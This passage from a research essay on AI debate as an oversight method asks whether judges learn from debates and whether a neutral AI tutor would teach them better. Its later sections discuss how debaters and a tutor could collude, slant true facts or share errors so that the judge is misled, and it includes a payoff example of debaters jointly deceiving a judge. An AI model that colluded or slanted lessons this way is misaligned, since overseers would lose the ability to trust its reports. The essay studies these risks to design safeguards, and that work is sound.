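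Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the three successful pairings but not in the other two. The critic had to tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. The judge also had to verify the critic's objection, rather than just summarise it and decide how far to believe it. Verifying meant taking the input on which the program supposedly fails and working out what the program does with it.

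The researchers read the judges' written reasoning to see how often they had done their own checking. In the successful pairings, judges had done so in 78% to 100% of correct verdicts, with or without a critic. In the two failed pairings, they checked less once a critic had spoken. The rate fell from 82% when the judge read the proposer's full defence to 31% in a full debate in one pairing, and from 67% to 53% in the other. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so we can't tell which matters more.

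To verify a critic's point, a judge needs to have the relevant skill already. The strongest example is Gemini 3 Flash, which solved only 12.5% of the grid puzzles on its own but could apply a proposed rule to a grid and check whether the rule failed, and it gained 14 points. The judge of the reading programme can check the sceptic's arithmetic, but has to take the sceptic's word that it applies to these pupils. A good lesson would let the judge check this for itself, rather than give it more claims to take on trust.

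The experiment doesn't show judges acquiring any such ability. In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critic scored within 3 points of the critic, which is consistent with judges making good use of the critic's judgment. Verdicts with and without the rebuttals that followed the critic's first statement agreed 94% to 99% of the time. The researchers also didn't test whether a judge who had seen one puzzle explained would do better on the next.

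### People who already hold a view

Human judges can learn something from a debate, but they also start with their own beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The participants judged claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking viral aerosols. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued for the claim and another argued against it over three rounds. Both had sources to cite, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

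Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% for the mainstream group and raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% for the sceptics. Among sceptics, the final difference between debate and consultancy was not significant.

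Judges often changed their answers after hearing a single consultant, whether the consultant argued for the truth or the falsehood. In the 83 consultancies where the judge started out wrong and the consultant argued for the truth, 74.7% of judges ended up right. In the 140 where the judge started out right and the consultant argued for the falsehood, only 49.3% stayed right. Debate swayed judges less. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

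These results concern only the claim under debate. A person who read that surgical masks filter better, and then agreed, may have learned how filtration works or only which side had the better citation. Each participant judged several claims, so anything they learned in one session could have helped in a later one, but the results pool the sessions without separating out that effect.

### A related question that nobody debated

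The study that comes closest to testing whether judges learn appeared in October 2026. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, very fast computers and "mirror" molecules. For each topic, they wrote ten narrower questions, each asking the judge to choose between a true and a false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

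The researchers recruited participants online and kept 507 of about 690 after quality checks. Each person first chose between two general statements about a topic, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably exceed the speed of sound. They then answered one of the narrower questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After a debate or a consultancy, they answered and rated their confidence again. Nobody judged more than one debate, because the researchers wanted to avoid what they call contamination between debates, though someone studying teaching would want to measure that effect.

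The results for the 261 people who judged alone were as follows.

| What participants did | Participants | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, then answered the same question again | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 | 0.028 |
| Questioned a consultant, then answered the same question again | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 | 1.0 |
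| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 | 57.1 | 1.0 |

The p-values are for accuracy, and the researchers adjusted them for multiple tests. They compared each person's answers before and after in the first two rows, and final accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing in the third.

On the debated question itself, 19 people switched from wrong to right after a debate and 4 switched from right to wrong. With a consultant, 16 switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, yet confidence rose by 16 points. The people who had first picked the false general statement gained most from a debate, going from 20.0% to 44.4% correct. This group had only 45 people, and the change was not significant after adjustment.

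Even the first row calls for caution. The debate group started at 41.3%, about 7 points below the average for all the human judges in the study. If some of that gap came from unlucky guessing, the group would have drifted back toward the average on a second attempt even without a debate, as the pupils in the reading programme did. That could account for at most about 7 of the 16 points gained. The final scores of the debate and consultancy groups, 53 right out of 92 and 39 out of 80, differ by 8.9 points with a standard error of about 7.6, so chance could easily explain the difference, though the gains differ more clearly. The researchers paid participants £16.93 an hour for the debates and £11.48 for the consultancies, so the groups may not have been equally attentive.

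People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Among everyone who had read a debate and would answer the same question again, including people who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who put their confidence at 75 or above. When people discussed the debate in groups of two to four, their average confidence rose by about 5 points, but their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A judge may therefore feel surer after an explanation just from hearing more talk, without having understood it.

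Only the third row is relevant to learning. These 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A reader who had realised from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should get this right.

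Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question afterwards. These figures don't establish Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit of debate transfers across related questions, because the second question may simply have been easier. The researchers therefore compared the 58.4%, or 52 people out of 89, with the 50% expected from guessing. The p-value is 1.0 after adjustment and would be about 0.14 without it. Their 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, which is consistent with no transfer or a considerable amount.

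The argument for transfer rests on the similar accuracy on debated questions (57.6%) and undebated ones (58.4%). But the interval for that difference is very wide. True accuracy on the debated questions could be as much as 13 points higher than on the undebated ones, or 15 points lower. The whole gain on debated questions was about 16 points, so the data are consistent with most of it not transferring to new questions. A group of 89 was too small to tell. Before any adjustment for multiple tests, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting transfer only if true accuracy on the new questions had been about 65%.

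Even if a larger study found an effect, the effect would concern facts more than concepts. The existence of supersonic airliners is a single fact, and most debates must have touched on it because the researchers required the debaters to argue consistently with the general statements. Where a topic did involve an unfamiliar idea, every participant had read an explanation of it in the questionnaire before the debate began, whichever protocol came next. For example, the general statement on exascale computing defines it as a billion billion calculations per second, and the one on mirror molecules explains what they are. In effect, the researchers acted as a neutral tutor in every condition, so the study can't show what happens when nobody teaches the judge or when the debaters have to.

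Carro and colleagues also ran the experiment with language models as judges. Those models usually answered correctly even before the debate, which helped some and hurt others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief.

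To give the judges a belief they could revise, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief. After a debate, judges with the true belief scored 96.5% on an undebated question, up from 88.9% on the earlier one, while those with the false belief scored 5.6%, down from 14.7%. Again the questions differed, and a model instructed to hold a belief may only be role-playing. Even so, the result suggests that measuring learning by how far a debate's influence spreads could mislead, since a mistaken belief might spread just as well.

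### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give three groups of judges the same questions and debates, and change only who teaches them. Each group should read the same total amount of text, since one arrangement might otherwise win simply because its judges read more. Michael and his co-authors doubled the consultant's allowance for the same reason. A fourth group that got no explanation would show whether any of the lessons helped.

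The judges would need to start with a real gap in their understanding. Barnes and Christiano screened for one by picking people who got an easy physics problem wrong, and a similar question would work here. The screening question would have to leave out the explanation, unlike the general statements in the October 2026 study, which included it.

After the lesson and before the verdict, each judge would take a short comprehension test about a case on a different subject from the debate. A test on regression to the mean might describe a clinic that picks the 50 patients with the highest blood pressure on Monday, gives them no treatment, and measures them again on Friday. A judge who has understood the concept will expect the average to fall, while one who has learned only that the reading programme was a waste of money won't know what to expect.

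After the verdict, the judge would decide new disputes without hearing a debate. Some should be cases where the concept doesn't apply. If a school picks pupils by lottery and their scores rise by 12 points, regression to the mean explains none of the rise, and a judge who has learned to distrust every improvement will get that case wrong. For the same reason, the sceptic should be right in half of the debates and the programme should work in the other half. Otherwise, a tutor who quietly pushed every judge toward scepticism would look like an excellent teacher whenever the sceptic was right.

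The number of judges depends on how small a difference the test has to catch. Suppose that accuracy is 60% under one arrangement and 70% under another, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, two-sided. The standard approximation for the number of independent judgments in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

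where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.7, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353.

A study with three groups would need about 1,060 judgments in total to reliably detect a 10-point difference between groups. With groups of 90, roughly the size in the October 2026 study, it would miss a real difference of 10 points about 70% of the time.

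The figure of 353 is for a single comparison. Comparing all three arrangements with each other takes three tests, and a simple correction for this raises the requirement to about 471 per group. If the true difference were 5 points (60% against 65%) instead of 10, even one comparison would need about 1,470 per group.

These judgments also have to be independent. Eight verdicts from one person provide less information than one verdict each from eight people, because a careful reader tends to be careful every time. If the correlation between one person's verdicts is 0.1, the required number of verdicts grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 600 from 75 people in each group. Recruiting 75 people per group would still be cheaper than recruiting 353, but the later debates would have to involve new concepts, since the judges would remember the earlier lessons.

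Lessons also vary in quality. A tutor might explain regression to the mean well and statistical power badly. A study with 353 judges per group but only one concept would mostly measure how good those few explanations happened to be. Researchers would have to spread the judgments over several dozen concepts before they could attribute the result to the teaching arrangement.

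## Would a single neutral tutor teach the judge better?

A neutral tutor doesn't have to win, so it can spend a thousand words explaining an idea with everyday examples, set the judge a practice case, and start again if the judge gets it wrong. A debater limited to 150 words can't do that. But a neutral tutor helps only if AI models can teach people ideas that are new to them, and if the judge can trust a lesson that no rival has attacked. There is more evidence for the first condition than for the second.

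### Can AI models teach people new concepts?

The hardest case is an idea that no person has yet had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach such ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. They extracted concepts from the program's internal workings, kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, and found chess positions that illustrated each one. Four grandmasters worked on some of these positions as puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

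This study tested the players on new puzzles, so it measured learning, which most debate experiments don't. But there were only four players, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The later puzzles may have been easier for these players, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves. Grandmasters also know almost everything else about chess, whereas a judge who doesn't understand a concept may lack the surrounding ideas too. Because AlphaZero can't explain its moves in words, the players learned from examples alone. Someone who learns a concept that way may recognise it on the board and still be unable to follow an argument about it.

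Some ideas may be hard to translate. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess model of grandmaster strength in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the model's early layers, but with 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play.

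A well-prepared AI tutor can teach ordinary concepts very well. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, ran a randomised trial in a Harvard physics course. Each student took one lesson in class, working through problems with other students under an instructor, and another at home with an AI tutor. Half had the tutor in the first week and half in the second. Students learned more with the tutor, and in less time.

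The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) gives preliminary figures for the 194 students. They averaged 4.4 on the final test after the tutor's lesson and 3.6 after the class, and gained about twice as much with the tutor. Together, these figures imply an average of about 2.8 before the lesson. The comparison was demanding because the course already used teaching methods that its staff had refined over many years. But two lessons are too few to show how long the learning lasted.

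The instructors had also done much of the tutor's work in advance by writing instructions for each lesson and vetting how the tutor would behave and give feedback. A statistician could do the same for a lesson on regression to the mean, but nobody could do it for a concept that only the debating models understand. Those are the concepts for which a judge would most need a tutor.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) covered statistics as well as algebra. The study gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the difference between the two kinds of hint was not significant. More capable models won't necessarily teach better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*,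 a meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer models, possibly because the older ones were capable enough for most of the lessons.

### Getting the answer without learning the idea

A tutor can also help people perform well without teaching them much. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand students. The students, all from one large high school in Turkey, took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some without AI.

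During practice, students with the ordinary version earned grades 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the protective version earned grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had it, because many had relied on it too heavily. The protective version, which gave hints instead of answers, largely prevented this harm, but its users did no better on the later test than students who had practised alone, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, not yet peer reviewed, that also suggests students skip the thinking that leads to learning when AI does the work.

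A judge could use a tutor as a crutch in the same way. Suppose the judge in the reading programme debate asks whether the pupils would have improved anyway, and the tutor answers, "Yes, by about 10 points." The tutor has then decided the case for the judge. To avoid this, the tutor should refuse questions about the dispute and set practice cases on other subjects.

A short comprehension test with the tutor switched off would be a more reliable measure of the judge's understanding than the judge's own sense of it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI in the Turkish study, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about what they had learned.

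### Why consultancy is a poor stand-in

Debate researchers have tested single advisers many times, but their consultancy results don't settle how well a neutral tutor would teach the judge, because the researchers assigned most of those consultants a side.

Even a consultant that argues only for answers it believes tells the judge about the case itself, including facts that settle it, whereas a tutor explains an idea and leaves the judge to apply it. A tutor could therefore help the judge more than the consultancy results suggest, because consultants have a motive to mislead, or less, because a consultant who is right can give the judge the answer.

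Consultancy and a lone tutor do share one weakness, in that no one has to challenge what the judge is told. A judge who hears only one account of an unfamiliar idea can't easily tell a good explanation from one that only sounds good.

### What a goal does to a true message

Even a mild goal changes how a model presents true facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested this with 160 scenarios in which someone has to make a decision, such as a family choosing a health insurance plan. Each scenario came with six facts, three that favoured the choice and three that counted against it. Twelve model configurations each summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once while working for an organisation that wanted, say, more families to enrol, but with no instruction to mislead anyone.

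The models left out very little in either version, so a reader checking for missing facts would have found almost nothing wrong. The neutral summaries included 99.6% of the adverse facts and 99.3% of the favourable ones. When the models had a goal, they included 98.5% and 98.9% respectively.

The order and wording changed much more. Three favourable and three adverse facts make nine pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact. With a goal, the favourable fact came first in about one more of those nine pairs, on average. Another model scored the wording of each mention of a fact as −1 if it hurt the organisation's goal, +1 if it helped, and 0 if it did neither. The average score rose by 0.202, equivalent to about one mention in five moving up a point. The shift in wording was significant in all 12 configurations, and the shift in order was significant in 11.

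In one pair of summaries, the neutral version gave the insurance plan's yearly limit on out-of-pocket costs as $8,900. The other version made it "just $8,900" and described the lack of ordinary cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net".

To test whether people would notice the distortion, two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was goal-driven. They could see all six facts. They picked the goal-driven summary as more favourable than the evidence warranted in 28 of 50 judgments on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 7 of 50 on the 25 pairs with the lowest. This small check suggests that the scores measure something readers would object to. A debate judge would find distortion harder to notice, having only the lesson and no full list of facts to compare it with.

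Larger models weren't consistently more balanced, and neither were models that reasoned before answering. Distortion depended more on the subject. Most models showed almost none in legal scenarios and the most in media, workplace and financial ones, where organisations often try to persuade people.

JANUS is a good reason not to give a tutor any goal in the dispute, but it doesn't show that a tutor without one would be fair. Giannouris and colleagues measured how far each model moved from its own neutral summary, so a slant present in both that summary and the version compared with it would not show up in most of their scores.

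### Informative conversations also persuade

Good lessons and effective persuasion are both conversations full of new information. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 adults in the UK to adopt set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

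A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the conversation by 3.6 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If a judge hears several debates, bias from one lesson could therefore affect later verdicts.

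Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight persuasion strategies. Providing facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.3 points compared with just telling the model to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values did less. Tailoring messages to the individual added only about 0.4 points. The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

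These models were told to change people's political opinions, not to explain concepts, so we can't use the figures to estimate how far a neutral tutor would sway a judge. But the results suggest that developers should be careful how they train one. In one experiment, a scoring model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and the system sent that reply. On open-source models, this added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3. A developer who rewarded a tutor whenever judges felt convinced would be selecting for much the same thing. Rewarding the tutor for the judge's score on a comprehension test would be safer, though it might then teach only what the test covers.

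### A tutor with no stake can still tilt the case

Suppose the only goal of the tutor for the reading dispute is for the judge to understand regression to the mean. It needs a worked example with a value for r, the correlation between the two tests. It might choose 0.5 because halves are easy to work with, or 0.9 because it has seen many examples based on long, consistent examinations.

If the judge also uses that value for the pupils who started 20 points below average and gained 12, the choice largely determines the verdict.

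| r in the tutor's example | Gain expected without help | Gain left for the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 points | 2 points |
| 0.7 | 6 points | 6 points |
| 0.9 | 2 points | 10 points |

All three lessons would be accurate, and the tutor would not have meant to help either side.

An example that uses the middle value can still mislead the judge. If the real correlation is 0.9, an example with 0.7 leads the judge to credit the programme with 6 points instead of 10. The tutor would do better to have the judge work through both ends of the range and to explain that the real value has to come from evidence about the test. A tutor has room for this longer explanation.

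A tutor can also favour one side by its choice of which concept to teach. Suppose that, apart from regression to the mean, weak readers who get no help fall another 4 points behind over the period. If r is 0.5, the pupils would have gained only 10 − 4 = 6 points without the programme, so the programme accounts for 6 of the 12 points instead of 2. A tutor who taught regression to the mean perfectly but never mentioned falling behind would have helped the sceptic. Both debaters therefore need a say in what the tutor teaches, even if neither does the teaching.

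### Teaching before the positions are known

One safeguard against these risks is to teach the judge before either debater takes a position, so that the tutor can't adjust the lesson to help whichever side is losing. But at that point nobody knows which part of the concept the dispute will depend on. That matters little for regression to the mean, which takes a few paragraphs to explain, but it would be a serious problem for a subject like quantum mechanics.

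Another option is to hide the disputed answers from the tutor. JANUS showed a model a scenario, the organisation's goal and a single unlabelled fact, and asked whether the fact helped or hurt the goal. The model matched the intended label 95% of the time. This suggests that a tutor that knows what the dispute is about will usually know which side each true statement helps, and could slant the lesson if it had any reason to.

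The organiser could instead let the debate begin, ask the judge which terms are unfamiliar, and send only those terms to the tutor. A tutor asked to explain regression to the mean, with no mention of schools, would learn much less about the debate. The tutor could still guess part of the argument, since people often raise regression to the mean to cast doubt on an apparent success. The organiser could disguise the request by asking for lessons on several concepts and showing the judge only the relevant ones.

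Hiding the dispute from the tutor prevents deliberate slanting but not accidental skews. A tutor that always uses r = 0.5 because the arithmetic is easy will keep doing so even if it knows nothing about the case.

A written instruction takes little effort and can help. When Giannouris and colleagues told two small models not to soften or amplify any fact, the shift in wording caused by the goal fell by nearly two-thirds in both models but didn't disappear.

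### Letting the debaters challenge the lesson

The debaters are well placed to catch accidental skews in the tutor's lesson. The debater defending the programme could point out afterwards that the tutor's example used r = 0.5 and ask the judge to repeat the calculation with 0.9. Lawyers can question a court-appointed expert in a similar way.

Letting the debaters object to the tutor's lesson works only once they know which sides they are on, because the check relies on each debater's selfish motive to object to a slant that hurts it. Having them approve the lesson before they know their sides might seem fairer, since it rules out selfish objections, but it would also leave them no reason to object. Each would be as likely to gain from a slant as to lose from it, so its expected reward would be the same either way.

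An objection should also be easier to follow here than when the debaters do all the teaching. The judge has already had a full lesson, so the debater can use its few words on the one point that is wrong. But a debater may attack even a fair lesson to make the judge doubt the whole idea. The rules could require each objection to include an alternative example, which the tutor must work through beside the original, so that a debater could add to the lesson but not remove any of it.

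### Accepting only what passes a check

The judge might also refuse to take the tutor's word for anything. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person accepts a model's claim only after it has passed enough checks, and rejects it as soon as it fails one. The model may answer clarifying questions, but its answers don't count as evidence.

The paper's example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement (for example, that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap), picks one at random, and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a clash, each random pick has a known minimum chance of finding it, regardless of the model's output.

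The same reasoning applies to any check with a known chance of exposing a false claim. If that chance is at least 20%, a false claim passes 14 checks in a row at most 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4% of the time, so a person willing to accept a false claim 5% of the time would need 14 passes. If the person does each check properly only 90% of the time, each check catches a false claim only 18% of the time in the worst case, and the person needs 16 passes.

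A judge could check much of a lesson on regression to the mean with dice, or with a spreadsheet that simulates them. Each of a thousand imaginary pupils gets one die roll for ability, which stays the same, and a fresh roll for luck on each test. A pupil's score is the sum of the two, so the average is 7. The pupils who score 4 or less on the first test will average about 3.3 on that test and about 5.2 on the next, which is roughly half the distance back to 7, although nobody taught them anything. They move halfway because ability and luck vary equally here, so the correlation between the two tests, r, is 0.5.

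The judge has now seen the effect without having to trust the tutor. But the dice can't show that real reading tests work this way, or what r is for the test this school used. They also can't show whether the tutor's choice of example is slanted, because a lesson built on r = 0.5 and one built on r = 0.9 would both pass the dice check. Checks like this can catch false statements, but to catch a misleading selection of true ones, the judge needs someone who will suggest a different example.

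### When would a lone tutor do less harm?

A simple calculation helps compare a lone tutor with debaters who do their own teaching. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities involved.

Let q be the probability that the tutor's lesson is skewed. Assume that a debater's lesson is always skewed, because the debater wants to win, and that the opponent exposes the skew with probability c. If each uncorrected skew does the same amount of harm, H, the expected harm per lesson is

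- with the lone tutor, q × H
- with the debater, (1 − c) × H.

The tutor does less harm when q is below 1 − c. If opponents expose 80% of skews, q must be below 20%. Over 100 disputes, the debaters' lessons would leave 20 uncorrected skews, compared with 15 from a tutor who skewed 15% of lessons and 30 from one who skewed 30%.

A skew is exposed only if the opponent finds it and the judge understands the correction. An expert opponent might find 95% of skews, but if the judge understands only 60% of the corrections, c is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The limit for the tutor then rises to 43%. The less the judge knows, the more often a tutor can go wrong and still do less harm than the debaters.

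The assumption of equal harm is doubtful, because judges may be less skeptical of a tutor who has no stake, so a skew from the tutor could mislead them more. If it did twice as much harm, the limit at c = 0.8 would fall from 20% to 10%. The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects the tutor. If the debaters could challenge its lesson and expose half of its skews, the limit would rise from 20% to 40%. With both changes, it would stay at 20%.

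The calculation also assumes that exposing a skew undoes all its harm, that tutor and debater teach equally well apart from the skew, and that only the number of skews matters. The last assumption makes the tutor look better than it is if the verdicts are also used to train the debaters. Debaters' skews favour whichever side is teaching, so they may partly cancel out over many disputes. But a tutor that always uses r = 0.5 pushes every dispute about a programme for low scorers in the same direction, and the debating models would learn to exploit this.

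## Can a tutor be independent of the debaters, and what if the models collude?

A tutor can have no stake in the verdict and still not be independent of the debaters. If one company trained the tutor and both debaters on the same data, the tutor may share the debaters' aims or mistakes. If its lesson then agrees with a debater's explanation, that agreement is weaker evidence than the judge might think.

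Independence can fail through collusion, tacit cooperation or correlated errors. In collusion, models that should check one another act together against the judge's interest. A tutor might choose a misleading example because it and one of the debaters have agreed on the verdict they want. Tacit cooperation can arise from a shared aim or habit, without an agreement. If the developer trained every model to be encouraging about schools, the tutor and the debater who credits the programme would both present it favourably, and the lesson would support the debater's argument without either model intending it. Correlated errors can occur without a shared aim. Both models might have learned from the same bad textbook that regression to the mean affects only games of chance, and repeat this in good faith.

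These failures need different remedies. Opposing rewards can break up collusion because they give each model a reason to expose the others. They help less against habits that come from training, and hardly at all against correlated errors, because a model can't expose a mistake that it also makes.

### What opposing rewards can prevent

Suppose the winner of a debate receives a reward of 1 and the loser receives 0. Any bargain that raises one debater's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6 then lowers the other's to 0.4, so a debater who cares only about this reward will refuse any bargain that raises its opponent's.

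The debaters have something to bargain over if they also want something that the judge doesn't award. Suppose that misleading the judge would bring each debater a further benefit worth 0.2. They could agree to mislead the judge and leave the winner to chance, and each would then expect 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 instead of 0.5. The contest would still be zero-sum, but their total payoffs would not. Training a model on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will care only about that reward. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that their debate experiments assume debaters who really oppose each other, and that advanced models might instead work together to deceive the judge, a problem they leave out of their analysis.

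The neutral tutor isn't competing in the debate, so it loses nothing by favouring one debater. If its reward is the judge's score on a comprehension test, a lesson that uses r = 0.9 may earn as much as one that uses r = 0.5. Even a slight preference for one debater could then determine which lesson the tutor gives the judge.

If a tutor favors one debater, the other still has a reason to object to the lesson. But if the two debaters collude, the tutor has no reason to object, and a tutor that never sees the debate wouldn't know there was anything to object to.

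### Drexler's argument that collusion is avoidable

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that collusion between AI systems depends on conditions that designers can control. He rejects the view of some safety researchers that highly capable systems will find a way to act together whatever their designers do, in which case adding more models would add no safety. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). The first two columns below paraphrase his conditions, and the third applies them to a debate with one tutor.

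| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | In a debate with one tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Few models have to take part | Many models have to take part | There are only three models |
| It works even if some models refuse | One refusal ruins it | A debater can object, but the judge has to understand the objection |
| The models have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposed aims | The debaters have opposed rewards but are often copies of one model; the tutor can be a different model |
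| The models communicate freely | Information passes through a few narrow channels | The debaters must read each other; the tutor needn't read the debate |
| They make repeated decisions that the others can observe | Each makes a single decision that the others barely see | The developer can keep debates separate, but training repeats them many times |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack this shared knowledge | The developer can withhold details, but the general method is public |

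Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the conditions in the second column. Competing proposals produce better answers, varied critics catch more errors, and a fixed model that treats each problem separately gives more stable results. If he is right, developers would give up little by protecting against collusion.

One objection is that if several systems much more capable than people could all do better by cooperating, the people who set their incentives shouldn't expect to have anticipated every way they could do it. This assumes that cooperating would benefit the systems and that each could rely on the others, and Drexler's conditions are meant to undermine both assumptions. The objection is strongest where the designers have misjudged the systems' goals.

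Another objection is that two copies of a model may each predict that the other will reason the same way, so they could cooperate without exchanging promises. It isn't clear how to train a model to reliably compete against a copy of itself. Drexler already lists similarity as something that makes collusion easier, so this is less an objection to his argument than to applying it to debates like those of Carro and colleagues, where both debaters were copies of one model.

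Drexler claims that *some* arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. But his claim doesn't show that a debate with one tutor would prevent it. That arrangement has three models, two of them possibly identical, and meets few of his conditions. He also argues from incentives and offers no experiments. His argument is a good reason to use a tutor unlike the debaters and to limit communication among the three models, but not to assume that they won't collude.

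### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

Even without collusion, the models may be wrong on the same questions. How often they agree can mislead as a measure of this, because two accurate models will often agree by both being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that allows for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It applies to multiple-choice questions and uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that make different mistakes count as disagreeing. The formula is

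CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the average chance that the two models' answers match when each answer is drawn according to that model's probabilities. The expected agreement is the same chance for two imaginary models with unrelated mistakes. Each imaginary model gives the right answer the same average probability as its real counterpart does and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options.

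Suppose two models both give the right answer an average probability of 70% on questions with four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on the right answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and on a wrong one 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 3% of the time, for a total of 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as two unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1.

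Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. The researchers don't claim to know the cause, and the result covers only multiple-choice tests.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models, even after allowing for shared developers and similar size. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. So as models improve, a judge may see fewer mistakes but be less likely to catch the remaining ones by asking a second model.

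Goel and colleagues also found that model judges favour models like themselves. Nine models graded 39 others' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as right, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). The correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across the nine judges. Part of this reflects accuracy, but with the graded model's accuracy held constant, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

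A model judge might therefore accept a mistaken lesson because it already shares the mistake, and a tutor checking a debater's explanation could approve it for the same reason. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, and the stronger models tended to improve more when they were less similar to the weaker ones. Training on answers is very different from a lesson, but the result suggests that a model judge may have more to learn from a tutor unlike itself.

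### What agreement between tutor and debater is worth

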